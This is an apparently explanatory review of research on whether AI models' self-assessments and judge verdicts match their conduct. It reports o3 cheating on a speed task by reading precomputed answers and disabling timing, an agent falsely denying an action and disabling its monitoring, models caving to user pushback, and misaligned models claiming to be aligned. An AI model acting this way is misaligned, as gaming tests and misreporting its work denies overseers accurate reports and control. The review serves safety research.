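Developers also use models to judge whether a reply breaks any of a long list of rules. A judge can read the whole list and give one verdict, or take each rule separately. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, require the two methods to agree. A "yes" here means that the reply breaks a rule, so it is the strict verdict. Counting "yes" as 1, "unsure" as ½ and "no" as 0, the verdict on a ruleset $C$ must equal the strictest verdict on any single rule $c_i$:

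$$Y_C = \max_i\, Y_{c_i}.$$

In Kleene's three-valued logic, an "or" statement is "yes" if any part is "yes", "no" if every part is "no", and "unsure" otherwise.

In a test, six judges checked 500 exchanges between users and AI systems against 57 short rules adapted from OpenAI's Model Spec. In one exchange, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old, and the AI gives doses and says it would probably try melatonin. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke the rule against regulated advice when given only that rule, but found no violation when given all 57.

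The judges were inconsistent in roughly 10–30% of exchanges when there were two rules, and in 40–80% when there were all 57. The single-rule verdicts were nearly always stricter. When the judges listed a verdict for every rule in one reply, their overall verdict almost always matched the list, so they could combine verdicts correctly. But they judged the same rule more leniently when it appeared with others.

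Taking the strictest of more verdicts should produce some growth by itself. If a judge has an independent 2% chance of wrongly answering "yes" to each rule, the strictest of two verdicts is wrong about 4% of the time and the strictest of 57 about 68% of the time. To check whether random variation caused the growth, Liao and colleagues took the median of five samples for each verdict, and the results hardly changed. But that check can't detect a false alarm that a judge repeats every time, so a lenient verdict on the whole list could be the correct one.

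### Training the verdict on the whole list

Liao and colleagues chose to change the verdict on the whole ruleset. They write that training the single-rule verdicts instead would be "equally valid" and that developers should make the choice explicitly.

Before training, they had Gemma-4-31B judge each rule twice on its own. The reward for a verdict on the whole ruleset is the estimated probability that it equals the strictest single-rule verdict. If $n_i$ is the share of verdicts on rule $i$ that were "no" and $m_i$ the share that were anything but "yes", the rewards are

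$$r(\text{yes}) = 1 - \prod_i m_i, \qquad r(\text{unsure}) = \prod_i m_i - \prod_i n_i, \qquad r(\text{no}) = \prod_i n_i.$$

Suppose the judge answers "no" twice on the first of three rules, "no" and "unsure" on the second, and "no" and "yes" on the third. An overall verdict of "yes" then earns the model 0.5, while "unsure" and "no" earn 0.25 each. Smaller rewards encourage the model to list a verdict for every rule and to match its overall verdict to that list.

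Two safeguards protect the single-rule verdicts. The reward uses verdicts recorded before training, so the model can't improve its score by changing its single-rule verdicts. Training also penalizes the model whenever its probabilities on single-rule prompts differ from the original model's.

On 500 new exchanges, the inconsistency rate fell from 0.709 to 0.375. Training mainly changed the verdicts that the researchers had chosen to change, which were those on the whole ruleset. The trained model changed 36.4% of these but only 3.7% of its single-rule verdicts, or about two of the 57 per exchange. It still used all three verdicts, and its reasoning about the ruleset grew from about 1,600 to 2,200 tokens.

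The same recipe also made Qwen3-8B much more consistent, but it then answered "yes" to almost every exchange, which makes it useless to a developer as a judge. It changed 81.6% of its verdicts on the whole ruleset and 10.3% of those on single rules. The reward makes this outcome likely for a judge prone to false alarms, because a single "yes" in either sample, on any of the 57 rules, gives "yes" a reward of at least 0.5.

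For these rules there are no reference verdicts, so neither experiment shows whether the judge became more accurate.

### When rules should be read together

A disagreement between the two methods isn't always an error. Courts read a statute as a whole and try to interpret its provisions as compatible. Two of the 57 rules are "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits" and "Be concise and conversational". A long reply to a user who asked for detail may break the second rule when a judge reads that rule alone, yet be the best way to satisfy both. Some of the largest shifts towards leniency were on style rules like this one. Requiring $Y_C$ to equal the maximum rules out such trade-offs, because every breach counts.

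In other cases, the verdict given with the full list of rules is harder to defend. In one, a passenger who is "buzzed" asks an AI whether she should take the wheel from her drunker husband, and it tells her to do so immediately. GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, marked this as breaking the rule against encouraging illicit behaviour when given that rule alone. With the full list, it dismissed the same rule because the advice was "encouraging safe behavior", a reason that doesn't come from any other rule.

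Liao and colleagues also gave the judges the Model Spec's ranking of the rules, so that a higher rule could override a lower one. This made three of the six judges more consistent and two less consistent. They then counted a missed violation only when it involved one of the highest-ranked rules. Each judge was still inconsistent in at least 20% of exchanges, which suggests that legitimate trade-offs with minor rules explain only part of the inconsistency.

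If the rules are unclear, a developer can rewrite them without changing the judge. Liao and colleagues had Gemma-4-31B revise the rules while generating difficult test cases. The two best versions made 17.8% and 21.4% of new exchanges consistent and 4.0% inconsistent. Both versions state which rules take priority when they conflict, which was previously left to the judge.

### Grounds for choosing a side

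A developer who has the ground truth can choose case by case. When the model answers "No" to whether its own answer is correct, checking that answer against the ground truth shows whether to correct the answer or the verdict.

If checking every case is too expensive, a developer can check a sample and side with the more accurate output. For an answer and its verdict, comparing their overall accuracy is enough. Under the label rule, cases with a "Yes" add equally to both, so only the conflicts make a difference. Among $N$ cases, let the verdict be right in $b$ of the conflicts and the answer in $c$. Then

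$$\text{accuracy of verdicts} - \text{accuracy of answers} = \frac{b - c}{N}.$$

The output that is more accurate overall is therefore right in most conflicts. In Mi and colleagues' tests on real search queries, Llama-3.1-8B's answers were right more often than its verdicts, so training the answers to agree with the verdicts would have discouraged correct answers in most conflicts. Averaged over all four question sets, the verdicts were slightly more accurate, so which output to trust can depend on the kind of question. Even a correct "No" verdict doesn't supply the right answer. If it rules out Sydney as Australia's capital, the model still has to find Canberra.

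Which output is better can also depend on the model. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation*, had models grade replies to medical questions against a list of criteria, either one at a time or all together. Their method, SARA, trains the joint verdicts to match the separate ones. They chose the separate verdicts as the target because these hardly change when a model grades the same reply again, but a consistent verdict can still be wrong. The last three columns of the table show agreement with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model they used as an outside standard, though its verdicts aren't ground truth either.

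| Model | Joint and separate verdicts agree, before → after | Separate verdicts, before | Joint verdicts, before | Joint verdicts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.9% → 87.4% | 72.9% | 77.3% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4% → 90.3% | 80.1% | 79.5% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.7% → 88.1% | 83.0% | 81.5% | 81.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.3% → 83.0% | 70.2% | 72.6% | 75.5% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B's joint verdicts agreed with GPT-4.1 more than its separate verdicts did. SARA made the model more consistent by lowering the joint verdicts' agreement almost to the level of the separate ones. Llama-3.1-8B also started with better joint verdicts, but they improved with training, so the starting accuracies don't fully determine the result. With only about 50 test conversations, differences of about a point could be due to chance. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that reading related criteria together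 may sometimes help a judge, and that SARA doesn't distinguish helpful context from interference.

Some conflicts have no factual answer. One user in the *Self-CTRL* experiment wanted harsh comebacks for a bullied girl in a story. After explanation training, the model supplied some comebacks under a narrower rule. After behaviour training, it refused and offered gentler alternatives. After training on both, it complied, but wrote an assertive reply instead of an insult. All three got the maximum consistency score, and people can reasonably disagree about which is best.

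When a model's explanation conflicts with its behaviour, the developer has to decide what the training is for. Someone auditing the model needs an accurate account of what it does now, so the explanation should change to match the behaviour. If people have already agreed on a rule, the behaviour should change to follow that rule, not one the model has just written. Training both outputs at once doesn't avoid the decision, because the result may then depend on which output happened to be harder to change.

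## What are the risks when self-assessment does not match conduct?

A wrong verdict does harm when someone acts on it. Users ask a chatbot "Are you sure?" before they rely on its answer. Some systems have a model check its own output and delete whatever it rejects. Developers ask a model how it would behave in situations that are too expensive or dangerous to test. A wrong "Yes" gives false reassurance, and a wrong "No" can make the model withdraw a correct answer. If developers use the verdicts to choose training examples, both errors end up in the next model's training data.

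### Asking "Are you sure?"

Asking again gives a model no new facts, so any correction has to come from what it already knows. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separated the stance in a user's reply, such as doubt or agreement, from any answer the reply suggests. In 81 cases, Qwen2.5-7B had answered a trivia question wrongly and repeated the error when asked again. Further asking, up to the fifth turn, corrected two of these answers, and starting a new chat corrected none. Supplying the right answer corrected 75–95%, depending on the wording. So users usually can't correct such an error unless they already know the answer.

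*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found that, after pushback, a small Qwen model and a small Llama model replaced correct answers with wrong ones 42% and 43% of the time, respectively, and wrong answers with correct ones only 12.5% and 14% of the time. Some imbalance is natural, since a model can move to many wrong answers but only one right one. But at these rates, pushback would raise accuracy only if fewer than about a quarter of the first answers were right. If 60% of Qwen's first answers were correct, at most 40% would be correct after pushback, and a developer who trained the model on the revised answers would be teaching it to do worse.

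The most damaging pushback differed between the two models. A bare "Are you sure?" moved Qwen more than appeals to authority or emotion did, while emotional appeals moved Llama most. Larger models also vary. When Saadat and Nemzer (2026) challenged four leading models on 200 reasoning and maths questions in *Certainty robustness*, some gave up correct answers and others held firm, and their accuracy before the challenge didn't fully explain the difference. *Who Flips?* (2026) found that counterarguments overturned correct answers more often on moral disputes, security studies and professional law than on maths.

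A separate verdict on the new answer can sometimes reveal that a model has been talked out of a correct one. In Tran's test, when a user got Qwen2.5-7B to abandon a correct answer by suggesting a wrong one, the probability the model gave to its answer being true fell by 0.85 on average. The average afterwards was therefore at most 0.15, meaning the model rated the answer it had adopted as probably false. The confidence it stated in words was less useful, because that fell as the conversation went on even when accuracy was steady or rising.

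### Filters that keep errors and discard correct answers

A system can also let the model decline to answer. When given this option, Qwen2.5-7B declined 94% of the questions it had twice answered wrongly, but also 62% of those it had twice answered correctly. Filtering out the questions it declined would therefore remove most of the consistently correct answers along with nearly all the persistent errors.

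Other self-checks let too much through. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave twelve models three facts about an invented user and had them write texts such as a dating profile or a description of the user's apartment. Each model then audited its own text for claims that the facts didn't support. A separate judge, Claude Opus 4.7, found that 35–49% of each model's claims were unsupported. (A human annotator agreed with the judge on 95% of a sample of 400 claims.)

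Qwen3-8B flagged only 13% of its claims as unsupported, while the judge flagged 49%. If both counted the same claims and all of Qwen's flags were right, deleting the claims Qwen flagged would still leave about 41% of the remaining claims unsupported. Self-preference bias may contribute to this leniency.

Within a single model, the audits ranked unsupported claims above supported ones with an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.83, so a developer could use them to decide which claims to check first. They were a poor guide for choosing between models, because models that reported fewer unsupported claims tended to make more of them, with a rank correlation of −0.60. That estimate comes from only twelve models and has an uncertainty range of −0.90 to +0.06, so the inverse relationship may not hold elsewhere.

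*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) warns that agreement between a model's self-report and another model's rating is no evidence that either matches human judgment. A reward based on that agreement could therefore train a model towards an error that both share.

### Harmful models that identify as aligned

A mismatch is riskier when developers ask whether a model is safe. A model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security holes, can start to behave harmfully in many other situations, which is called *emergent misalignment*. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) produced it in six copies of Qwen 2.5 32B by fine-tuning each on a different kind of bad example.

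The researchers asked each copy 350 questions about stereotypes, dangerous advice and other sensitive matters, repeating each question ten times, and a judge model rated how harmful every reply was. They also showed each copy 150 pairs of descriptions, one of an aligned AI system and one of a misaligned one, and asked which it resembled. Finally, they showed the copy one of its own replies beside an invented alternative and asked it to choose the one it was more likely to write. The table gives the results for Qwen and for a replication with Llama 3.1 70B.

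| Fine-tuning data | Chose the misaligned description: Qwen | Chose the misaligned description: Llama | Claimed its own harmful replies: Qwen | Claimed its own harmful replies: Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 96–100% | 95% | 99% | 90% |
| Extreme sports advice | 96–100% | 81% | 93% | 81% |
| Bad medical advice | 96–100% | 76% | 88% | 67% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 1% | 14% | 25% |
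| Bad security advice | 0% | 10% | low | 30% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 14% | low | 41% |

The Qwen copies trained on financial, sports and medical advice gave at least one harmful reply in ten attempts on 87–93% of the questions. Weckauff and colleagues call these *coherent-persona* models because they behaved harmfully and identified as misaligned. The *inverted-persona* models, trained on code, security and legal advice, always identified as aligned but gave a harmful reply to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively. A developer who relied on which self-description the models chose would have passed these three models as safe.

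Counting only the worst of ten replies makes the mismatch look larger than it might be in ordinary use. A model that gave a harmful reply one time in ten would give at least one harmful reply in ten attempts on about 65% of questions. The code model's claim to be aligned could therefore be fairly accurate about its usual reply, but relying on that claim would still be dangerous for a product that answers many people.

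The test with two replies also shows which kind of text a model presents as typical of itself, not whether it can identify text it wrote. Each harmful reply appeared beside a harmless alternative, and each harmless reply beside a harmful one, so a model that always chose the harmless text would seem to recognise all its harmless replies and none of its harmful ones. The code model came close to this, choosing its own reply 97% of the time when it was harmless and 14% when it was very harmful.

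When the models rated the harmfulness of particular replies, the two groups no longer differed. All six rated their harmful replies too low and their harmless ones too high. These errors towards the middle of the scale may be ordinary noise, but they suggest that the inverted models were no worse than the others at judging a given text, although they described themselves differently in general.

### An earlier study in which models reported their misalignment

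Two months earlier, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) had reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then retrained them on correct answers or secure code. The models rated themselves in four ways, such as choosing between the words "aligned" and "misaligned" or giving a number from 0 to 10. Both scores in the table run from 0 (harmless or aligned) to 1 and are averaged over the three sizes.

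| Training | Harmfulness of replies | Self-assessed misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Wrong trivia, then correct trivia | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Insecure code, then secure code | 0.24 | 0.29 |

Self-assessment rose and fell with harmfulness, with a rank correlation of 0.79 across 15 models. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that developers can get useful safety information by questioning a model.

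The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. On the same self-assessment scale, the later study's inverted models scored 0.28 to 0.41, close to the 0.40 of the GPT-4.1 code models and well above the 0.04 of the original Qwen. The earlier study tested whether the score rose after harmful training, and it did. The later study also had models choose between two descriptions, and a model that leans only 60–40 towards "aligned" can choose it every time. A developer could notice the rise by comparing scores from before and after fine-tuning, but would miss it by asking a single either-or question.

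The training data also differed. The later study did not use wrong trivia, which had produced the clearest self-reports in the earlier one, and it added security and legal advice. Vaugrante and colleagues suspected that their code models reported less misalignment because they were less misaligned. That can't explain the results for the security and legal models, which were about as harmful as the coherent ones. The Llama results suggest that the data matters more than the model family, but Weckauff and colleagues don't know which property of the data is responsible.

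In the earlier study, retraining the smallest trivia model on correct answers cut its self-assessed misalignment from 0.72 to 0.16, but the harmfulness of its replies fell only from 0.73 to 0.60. A developer who checked the retraining by asking the model would have wrongly believed that it had worked.

### Predictions about oneself

Models that nobody has deliberately misaligned also describe themselves poorly. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with what they did in nine evaluations, on topics such as demographic bias, cheating on tasks and lying under pressure. Each evaluation has many conditions, and the models had to predict how often they would show the measured behaviour in each one. In the evaluation of *sycophancy*, or excessive deference to the user, the conditions are exam subjects and the behaviour is dropping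 a correct answer under pushback. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual rates, where 1 is perfect and 0 means that the predictions don't help to rank the conditions.

| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's report about itself, from a description | +0.04 |
| Its report about AI agents in general, from a description | +0.16 |
| Its prediction about itself, given its record in other conditions | +0.19 |
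| Its prediction about itself, given the exact test items | +0.24 |
| Its prediction about AI agents in general, given the exact items | +0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, given the exact items | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 |

Showing the items helped, but asking the model about itself did not. The difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is within the margin of error, so the general question did at least about as well. The predictions also fitted other models' behaviour almost as closely as the model's own. If a model had special access to its own tendencies, its predictions should have fitted its own behaviour best. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models mostly repeat a general theory of how AI assistants behave.

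Models made more flattering predictions when speaking in the first person. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models working from a description predicted a rate 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. On an evaluation of ability, where a high rate is good, they predicted a higher rate for themselves. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never give in to pushback in any exam subject, but it did give in, at rates that varied by subject. A model's statement that it would not do something is therefore little reassurance that it won't.

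Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were not detectably better than smaller models at reporting on themselves, though a modest improvement can't be ruled out. Fine-tuning a model on its own record improved some predictions but also changed the behaviour being predicted. Self-CTRL avoided part of that problem by penalising changes in behaviour while training the explanations.

Self-reports can predict behaviour better when the question is specific and the behaviour follows in the same conversation. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked eleven models about their intentions and then gave them tasks that tested those intentions. For risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, the average correlation was +0.40, similar to that in people. When the questions and the task came in separate conversations, the correlation disappeared for sycophancy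 and weakened for honesty. The earlier replies had probably been acting as instructions, an effect that is lost when a developer interviews a model in one conversation and deploys it in another.

On implicit bias, the correlation between self-assessment and conduct within a conversation was −0.59. The more strongly a model said it intended to avoid stereotypes, the more stereotyped its associations tended to be.

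### Cheating that a model disowns

METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, described a different mismatch in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It had asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program, but o3 wrote one that found the correct result the scoring system had already calculated and disabled part of the timing. When METR asked whether this plan followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, it reliably judged its cheating to be acceptable.

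The ten "no" verdicts were accurate, so better self-assessment wouldn't have fixed the problem. Telling o3 not to cheat also had almost no effect on another task, where it still planned to cheat in most runs. Models also claim in general terms that they would never cheat, so asking them before a task is more misleading than asking afterwards. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that an agent had falsely denied taking an action, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

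### Mistaken, inconsistent and deceptive verdicts

Suppose an agent reports that it tested a program when it had not. This verdict is *mistaken* if the agent lacks the correct information, perhaps because the start of a long task is no longer in its prompt. It is *inconsistent* if it conflicts with something else the agent produces, such as an earlier message saying that no tests had run. It is *deceptive* if the agent has the correct information and gives the false report because of its effect on the reader.

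These labels can overlap. A deceptive agent may contradict its own notes, or it may tell the same false story every time. The label rule can't detect consistent lies or consistent mistakes.

The first step is to check the report against a record that the model didn't write, such as a log of the commands it ran. This comparison shows whether the report is false, but not why. The table shows the expected pattern of results from further checks.

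| Check | Mistaken | Inconsistent | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again in new conversations | Usually the same false verdict | Different verdicts | The same false verdict while incentives stay the same |
| Change what an admission costs | Little change | No clear pattern | More false verdicts when honesty is costly |
| Read the model's reasoning | Reasons that support the false verdict | Different reasons in different runs | The truth, then a reason to hide it |
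| Show the model the log | A correction | Often a correction | Continued denial or a new excuse |

None of these checks is decisive. Blandfort and Pawar tried a questionnaire in which a model states only how many items on a list apply to it, so that it doesn't admit misconduct in any single reply. Where direct questions had failed to reveal misconduct, the questionnaire failed too, which suggests that the models were unaware of it. Yet in one evaluation of harmful conduct, models denied everything when the question named any particular model but gave graded predictions about AI agents in general, so they could express more than they did in their first-person replies. A trained habit of denying harm would produce the same pattern without any aim to mislead, and Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that they can't fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

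Internal activations could help if they indicated the truth when the model's verdict was false. But a detector that seems to track truth may track something else. Tran trained a detector to recognise correct first answers from Qwen2.5-7B's activations and then left it unchanged. Its score rose when the model corrected an error, but it also rose on 79 of 80 questions where the model kept a wrong answer. On this model, the detector tracked persistence rather than truth. The pattern didn't hold on new questions for four other models, so a detector has to pass this test separately for each model.

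Weckauff and colleagues found that harmful behaviour and self-assessment lay along nearly perpendicular directions in the activations. That would fit a model whose self-description isn't connected to its conduct, in which case its claim to be aligned isn't a lie. The angle is weak evidence, since most directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Stronger evidence is that detectors trained on one of the two didn't reliably predict the other. Even an accurate confession may not be based on the model's own behaviour. A model that has learned to play a malicious character may call itself misaligned just because such a character would.

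When it is available, written reasoning gives the most direct evidence of intent. METR built a classifier to detect cheating in o3's private reasoning, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 earlier queries. METR then reviewed the 15 highest-scoring cases and confirmed that the reasoning discussed the cheating, much as o3's visible output did. o3 described its strategy openly, so a reader could tell it was not hiding anything. If the reasoning leaves out the motive, a reader can't tell a deceptive verdict from a mistaken one.

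## Can training for agreement do harm?

A model that is consistently wrong can score as high on agreement as one that is consistently right, so training for agreement could strengthen a fault. Africa and Mani (2026) tested this in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, using 108 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model to misbehave in one of four ways, trained it for consistency, and then measured how often it still misbehaved.

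The reward-hacking models had learned tricks such as writing programs that return the expected test results without solving the problem. The models with emergent misalignment had learned from risky financial advice and were tested for harmful replies to unrelated questions. The sycophantic models had been shown about 20 problems in which a user correctly gives the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirms it. In the test, the user gave a wrong answer, such as 8 for 48 and 18 (the correct answer is 6). The remaining models had learned the misleading shortcut of rating a restaurant review as positive if it mentioned the ambiance.

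The table shows the average change, in percentage points, that seven consistency methods made to three of these faults in models of up to 20 billion parameters. The control trains a model on its single most probable answer to each prompt, without scoring or comparing anything.

| Method | What the model learns from | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Confidence | The most probable of three sampled answers | −2.8 | 0.0 | +4.2 |
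| Diverse-Decoding | The answer that a separate model ranks highest | −27.7 | +0.2 | −1.7 |
| Multi-View | Answers that stay the same in another format | −2.0 | −1.4 | +4.2 |
| Self-Refinement | Its revision of its own draft | −11.6 | −5.3 | +7.8 |
| Self-Rewarding | Its answer, preceded by its own score for it | −1.5 | −1.9 | +6.0 |
| BCT | Its answer to the same prompt without a misleading cue | −48.5 | −17.5 | +10.0 |
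| ACT | Its activations for the same prompt without the cue | −55.2 | −17.2 | +18.8 |
| Control | Its most probable answer | −7.1 | −0.8 | −0.7 |

Of the seven methods, only Self-Rewarding has the model give a verdict on its own answer, a score from 0 to 5. The score doesn't determine which answers the model learns from, because every answer goes into the training data with its score in front. In Self-Refinement, the model reviews its draft but never states whether the draft was right. The other five methods compare or choose between answers, or compare activations. Unlike FLORA, none of the seven trains a model to prefer the answers it approves, so the results concern agreement in general more than the label rule.

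Across all models and methods, emergent misalignment fell in 72% of runs and reward hacking in 63%, but sycophancy fell in only 25%. Use of the shortcut fell in 50%, as it would by chance. A run with no change counts as one without a fall, so sycophancy didn't necessarily rise in the other 75%. (Africa and Mani report 602 runs in total, but their results by fault add up to 682, apparently because the total includes only half the BCT and ACT runs.)

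The largest falls came from BCT and ACT, but these two methods may have damaged the models. Africa and Mani report average MMLU scores of 26% after BCT and 28% after ACT, close to the 25% expected from guessing, compared with about 52% after the other methods. Their breakdown by model gives much lower scores for the other methods, so the size of the gap is unclear. A model that can barely answer questions may also be too impaired to cheat. Its sycophancy score is also hard to interpret, because the judge had to label every reply as either agreeing with the user or correcting them, even if it did neither.

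Earlier work found that BCT and ACT reduce sycophancy in ordinary models. Both teach a model to respond to a misleading prompt as it would to a clean one, which helps only if its response to the clean prompt is sound. Africa and Mani's models often showed the fault on clean prompts too, so they had little good behaviour to copy.

### Does choosing the best answer explain the changes?

Some consistency methods generate several candidates, score them and train on the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani prove when this kind of selection makes misbehaviour more common. Let $M = 1$ if an answer misbehaves, let $S$ be its score, and let

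$$\eta(s) = P(M = 1 \mid S = s)$$

be the share of misbehaving answers among those with score $s$. If $\eta$ never decreases as the score rises, the highest-scoring of $k$ independent answers misbehaves at least as often as a single answer, and a larger $k$ can only make this worse or leave it unchanged. If $\eta$ never increases, selection has the opposite effect.

The proof uses the fact that the best of $k$ scores tends to be higher than a single score, since it is below a given value only if all $k$ are. The selected answer's chance of misbehaving is the average of $\eta$ over these higher scores. Suppose half of a model's answers score high, and 60% of those misbehave, compared with 40% of the low-scoring answers. A single answer then misbehaves 50% of the time. With three candidates, the chance that at least one scores high is 7/8, so the selected answer misbehaves $\tfrac{7}{8} \times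 60\% + \tfrac{1}{8} \times 40\% = 57.5\%$ of the time.

The measured curves were mostly too flat for this to be the main cause. When Africa and Mani sorted answers into ten groups by score, the share that misbehaved usually varied by less than 10 points between groups. For Diverse-Decoding with a reward-hacking Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the share ranged from 47% to 56%. Selection on such a curve can't change the share of misbehaving training examples by more than about 10 points, yet Diverse-Decoding cut reward hacking in the smaller models by 27.7 points on average.

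The clearest slope was for reward hacking in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where higher-scoring answers showed less reward hacking. Africa and Mani's proposition predicts that reward hacking will fall in that case, and it did, by 14.9 points on average. They nevertheless take the slope as a sign of amplification.

Generating more candidates didn't reliably help either. In one experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, Self-Rewarding reduced reward hacking from 22.8% to about 18% with one candidate per prompt, but only to about 21% with 16.

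Africa and Mani conclude that the main cause is a shift in the training text. A method produces text that differs from what the model would normally write, and training on that text changes the model whichever candidate is chosen. The control supports this for two of the faults, since it reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%. Much of the apparent benefit of consistency may therefore come from ordinary fine-tuning on a model's own text.

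The control barely changed sycophancy on average, while four of the five methods that generate training text raised it by 4 to 8 points. Africa and Mani attribute this rise to selecting and refining answers, but Self-Rewarding, which had the second-largest rise of the five, did neither in the main experiment. In paired comparisons with the control, only Multi-View's effect on sycophancy was statistically significant.

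The rise also came almost entirely from one model. Averaged over the same five methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and fell by 0.2 points in its instruction-tuned version. The average rise over all five models was about 4.1 points, and the base Llama alone contributed 4.0 of those (one fifth of 19.8), so the other four models must have averaged close to zero. Africa and Mani conclude that instruction tuning protects a model, but they compared only this one pair, and the low average for the other models suggests that something else about the base Llama may matter.

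### Stable faults and larger models

Africa and Mani suggest that training for agreement weakens faults that take many forms and strengthens those that always take the same form. Their sycophantic models kept to a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while the reward-hacking models used many different tricks. When two sizes of Llama wrote training answers to the same prompts, their outputs differed about ten times as much on reward hacking as on sycophancy. This evidence is indirect because a difference between two models doesn't show how stable either one is.

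Training for agreement can also affect a fault differently depending on the model's size. With the 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking didn't fall in any of ten runs and rose by 23 points on average, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten. Africa and Mani suspect that larger models cheat more coherently, but these runs used only two models and one random seed.

Africa and Mani recommend testing a model's safety both before and after consistency training. They used StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests on which a higher score means more harmful help. After training, the score was higher in 489 of 494 runs, and the average had risen from 0.003 to 0.113. They report no StrongREJECT score for the control, so ordinary fine-tuning may have had the same effect.

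### Losing disagreement as a warning

Training can also do harm without making any output less accurate. Suppose one detector misjudges 25% of a model's answers, another misjudges 30%, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one is wrong, which happens in $0.25 \times 0.70 + 0.75 \times 0.30 = 40\%$ of cases. Both are wrong in $0.25 \times 0.30 = 7.5\%$ of cases, which is 12.5% of the cases where they agree.

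Suppose training for agreement makes the second detector copy the first. They then never disagree, and 25% of their shared judgments are wrong. The table also shows a halfway stage, where the second detector copies the first in half the cases and judges independently in the rest.

| Cases in which the second detector copies the first | Detectors disagree | Both wrong | Errors among agreeing cases |
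|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| Half | 20% | 16.3% | 20.3% |
| All | 0% | 25% | 25% |

Before training, a developer with 1,000 answers could check the 400 on which the detectors disagreed and find 175 of the first detector's 250 errors. Checking 400 answers at random would find only about 100. After training, there are no disagreements to guide the search, and the first detector still makes 250 errors. The second detector's error rate falls from 30% to 25%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would think the training had worked. Training can also make the better judge copy the worse one, as when it made Qwen3-8B's verdicts more consistent but moved them further from GPT-4.1's.

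Disagreement also becomes rarer when both detectors improve. If each misjudged only 10% of answers and their errors stayed independent, they would disagree on 18% of answers, and when they agreed, they would be wrong only about 1.2% of the time. A fall in disagreement doesn't show which of these has happened, so a developer has to check some of the agreeing cases against ground truth.

The same can happen to a model's verdicts on its own answers. If training teaches the model to approve whatever it tends to answer, it will stop giving "No" verdicts but still give wrong answers. To keep that warning, developers can leave one judge out of the training, such as a copy of the model saved beforehand. The copy is useful only if it judges well enough, which the starting model in Dash and colleagues' experiment did not.

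### Is it always unreasonable to be inconsistent?

In 1952, the mathematician Raymond Wilder apologised in the preface of his textbook for its errors. A later reprint contained three pages of corrections, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*. In 1965, the philosopher D. C. Makinson quoted the apology to illustrate what became known as the *preface paradox*. Wilder had good reason to believe each claim in his book, but he also had good reason to believe that at least one was false, since he knew he was fallible. It would be odd to call him irrational, even though these beliefs can't all be true.

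The paradox depends on *agglomeration*, the principle that if it is rational to believe each of two claims, it is rational to believe both together. Applied repeatedly, the principle implies that it is rational for Wilder to believe his whole book was correct. Henry Kyburg had already rejected it in 1961 because of a similar problem with lotteries. If 99% certainty is enough for belief, a person can believe of each ticket in a 100-ticket lottery that it will lose, while knowing that one will win. Kyburg concluded that people shouldn't believe a contradiction but may hold a set of beliefs that can't all be true. Jacquette argues in *Logic of the Preface Paradox* that the author's two claims can be stated without inconsistency.

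A language model that gives many verdicts is in the same position as Wilder. Suppose it answers 100 questions, each with an independent 95% chance of being right. "Yes" is the better verdict on each answer, but the chance that all 100 are right is $0.95^{100} \approx 0.6\%$, so "No" is the better verdict on whether the whole set is correct. Training the model to make these 101 verdicts consistent would make it either reject at least one answer that is probably right or approve a set that almost certainly contains an error.

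This problem affects Liao and colleagues' requirement that the verdict on a whole list of rules match the strictest single-rule verdict. A judge can be nearly sure that a reply complies with each rule and still think it probably breaks at least one, because the small doubts can add up. In their experiment, however, the judges were usually more lenient about the whole list than about single rules, which the preface paradox can't justify.

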